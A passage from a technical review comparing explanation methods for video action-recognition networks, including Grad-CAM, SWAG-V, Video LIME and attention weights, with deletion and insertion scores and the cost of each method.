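Vasu and colleagues also searched for verbs that the network might recognise without motion. For "wash", the time mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the network's confidence in the verb was about 90%. They suggest that it may recognise washing from a sink or running water. The hypothesis is reasonable but rests on five clips. An average below one also means that some masks kept no frames, leaving no kept frame to copy. According to the published formula, each frame would then take its content from a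 nearby frame, and much of the movement could survive. Repeating a single frame throughout the clip would be a cleaner test, which they propose but don't report running.

### Comparisons with Grad-CAM

Vasu and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but three other studies used it as a baseline.

Hartley and colleagues developed SWAG-V, which divides a clip into about 120 patches that extend through time and scores each patch by the average gradient of its pixels. Uchiyama and colleagues developed adaptive occlusion, which hides a small square of the video and moves the square with the motion so that it keeps covering the same object. In *REVEX* (2024), Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues adapted six removal methods to video, four of which already worked on images. Of the six, Video LIME performed best on deletion and insertion. It blurs about half of roughly 200 patches at random, repeats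 this 1,000 times and fits a linear model to estimate each patch's effect on the score.

The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Network and data | Grad-CAM | STEP | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | C3D, Kinetics-400 | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.227 |
| Hartley and colleagues | R(2+1)D, Kinetics-400 | 0.329 | 0.192 | 0.270 |
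| Uchiyama and colleagues | R3D, UCF101 | 0.426 | 0.414 | 0.489 |
| Uchiyama and colleagues | R(2+1)D, UCF101 | 0.429 | 0.457 | 0.507 |
| Gaya-Morey and colleagues | TANet, three datasets | 0.324 | not tested | 0.596 |
| Gaya-Morey and colleagues | TPN, three datasets | 0.491 | not tested | 0.615 |

Grad-CAM lost to the new method in five of six rows, but it beat STEP in three of four with far less computation. The margins also depend on how each study ran the test. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used the same blur to create the explanations and to score them, which favours methods that learned from blurred clips. They argue that researchers should measure how a network responds to random changes and account for this when scoring a method. Hartley and colleagues chose the number of patches in SWAG-V by optimising the same two scores on R(2+1)D, but SWAG-V still lost to Grad-CAM on that network.

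Deletion also favours maps that highlight scattered pixels, because removing them damages the whole picture, while insertion favours maps that highlight connected regions, because these make a recognisable picture. In Hartley and colleagues' comparison on R(2+1)D, guided backpropagation, which produces fine, speckled maps, had the best deletion area (0.035), but its insertion area (0.287) was worse than that of a map centred on a random point (0.322). Grad-CAM's smooth maps had the joint best insertion area on that network (0.447) but a mediocre deletion area (0.118).

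For time profiles, the bigger problem is that all three studies remove pixels across space and time together, so a map can do well by highlighting the right part of the picture in every frame. In Uchiyama and colleagues' tests on R3D and R(2+1)D, neither Grad-CAM nor adaptive occlusion could identify a moment. Grad-CAM gave every frame the same heatmap, while the moving square in adaptive occlusion covers an object from the first frame until it leaves the picture. Gaya-Morey and colleagues criticise adaptive occlusion for ignoring timing. Their own methods divide the clip in time (Video RISE cuts it into four stretches), but their tests don't measure whether the timing is right.

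Researchers could check this with the maps they already have by averaging each map's values within each frame, then removing whole frames in order of their averages.

### Weights inside the network

Some networks compute a weight for each frame while making their decision. These weights seem to explain the decision without Grad-CAM or a search.

Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022) tested such weights on temporal colour constancy in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*. The task is to estimate the colour of the light in the last frame of a video from that frame and the ones before it, so that a camera can correct the picture. They trained nine networks that weight regions of the picture, moments in time or both, using attention, *confidence* or a combination. A separate module produces the attention weights, whereas the network learns confidence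 as an extra feature map. A frame's confidence weight is the average of that map.

The study adapted two tests from research on language models:

- Replace the learned weights with fixed random ones. If the network estimates the colour just as well, the learned weights are a poor explanation of how it does so.
- Transfer the learned weights to a network that can't relate one frame to another, because a simpler layer replaces its recurrent layer. If the weights carry information about how the frames relate, the second network should become more accurate.

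Rizzo and colleagues conclude that confidence is faithful but attention is not. They suggest that confidence is more closely connected to the output because the network learns it together with its other features.

The researchers point out that the first test can miss a network's reliance on its learned weights. If those weights happen to be similar to the random ones, swapping them changes little, so the researchers also measured how much the two sets differed. Passing both tests shows that the weights matter to the network's accuracy in general, but not that the frame with the highest weight in a particular clip was decisive. Showing that would still take a removal test.

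Ranking frames by a transformer's attention weights, as STAA does, also did badly in Wijayasingha's insertion tests. STAA scored 0.468 on V-JEPA 2 and 0.385 on TimeSformer, well below the random order on both.

### What places the start and end of an action

Lan and colleagues found that evidence for an action's class is a poor guide to what moves its start and end times, so their November 2026 method explains the boundary itself, in seconds. A time step with a positive score pushes the boundary later, and one with a negative score pushes it earlier.

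The method restores missing time steps in many random orders, as it does for class scores, with two changes. First, it restores neighbouring steps in groups that match the detector's divisions of time. A partly restored video has artificial edges between missing and present steps, which the detector could mistake for the start or end of an action.

Second, it adds comparisons that leave most of the video intact, because comparing the video with an empty one mixes up why the detector placed a boundary at all with why it placed it at that moment. To explain the start of a predicted action, these comparisons remove only its first sixth, third or half, and to explain the end, only its last sixth, third or half. The method then averages these results with those from the random orders.

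Lan and colleagues tested the method on 942 detections from two detectors and two datasets and report that it was more faithful than existing methods. They selected only detections that had at least 70% overlap with the annotated action, so the results don't cover detections with badly placed boundaries, which an auditor might most want to explain.

### Cost and coverage

The reported times come from different networks and computers, so only the large differences mean much.

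| Method | Work for one clip | Reported time | Tested on time alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | one forward and one backward pass | 0.02–0.15 s | yes, by Wijayasingha |
| SWAG-V | the same, plus dividing the clip into patches | 0.26–0.74 s | no |
| Adaptive occlusion | 196 altered clips | 0.73 s | no |
| Video LIME | 1,000 altered clips | varies with the network | no |
| Separate masks | 500 rounds of adjustment | 12–18 s | yes, but not against Grad-CAM |
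| STEP | up to about 2,000 passes | 11–124 s | only with an added time mask |
| Temporal freeze masks | 300 rounds of adjustment | not reported | yes, but not against Grad-CAM |
| Frame-subset search | 135 altered clips for the first set | not reported | yes, against Grad-CAM |
| Exact Shapley values for 16 frames | 65,536 sets of frames | not reported | only a sampled version, against Grad-CAM |

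The figure of 135 comes from trying 16 frames in the first round of the search, 15 in the next and so on down to two. Finding further sets takes more runs, but the computation is small for an auditor with a few disputed clips. Grad-CAM's speed matters more when there are thousands of clips.

READ and MambaLRP were also tested on whole frames, but against Layer-CAM rather than Grad-CAM. Wijayasingha's study is therefore the only one here that directly compares Grad-CAM with its alternatives on whole frames alone. A fairer comparison would run deletion as well as insertion, and would replace the missing frames with content that none of the methods had used to choose its frames.
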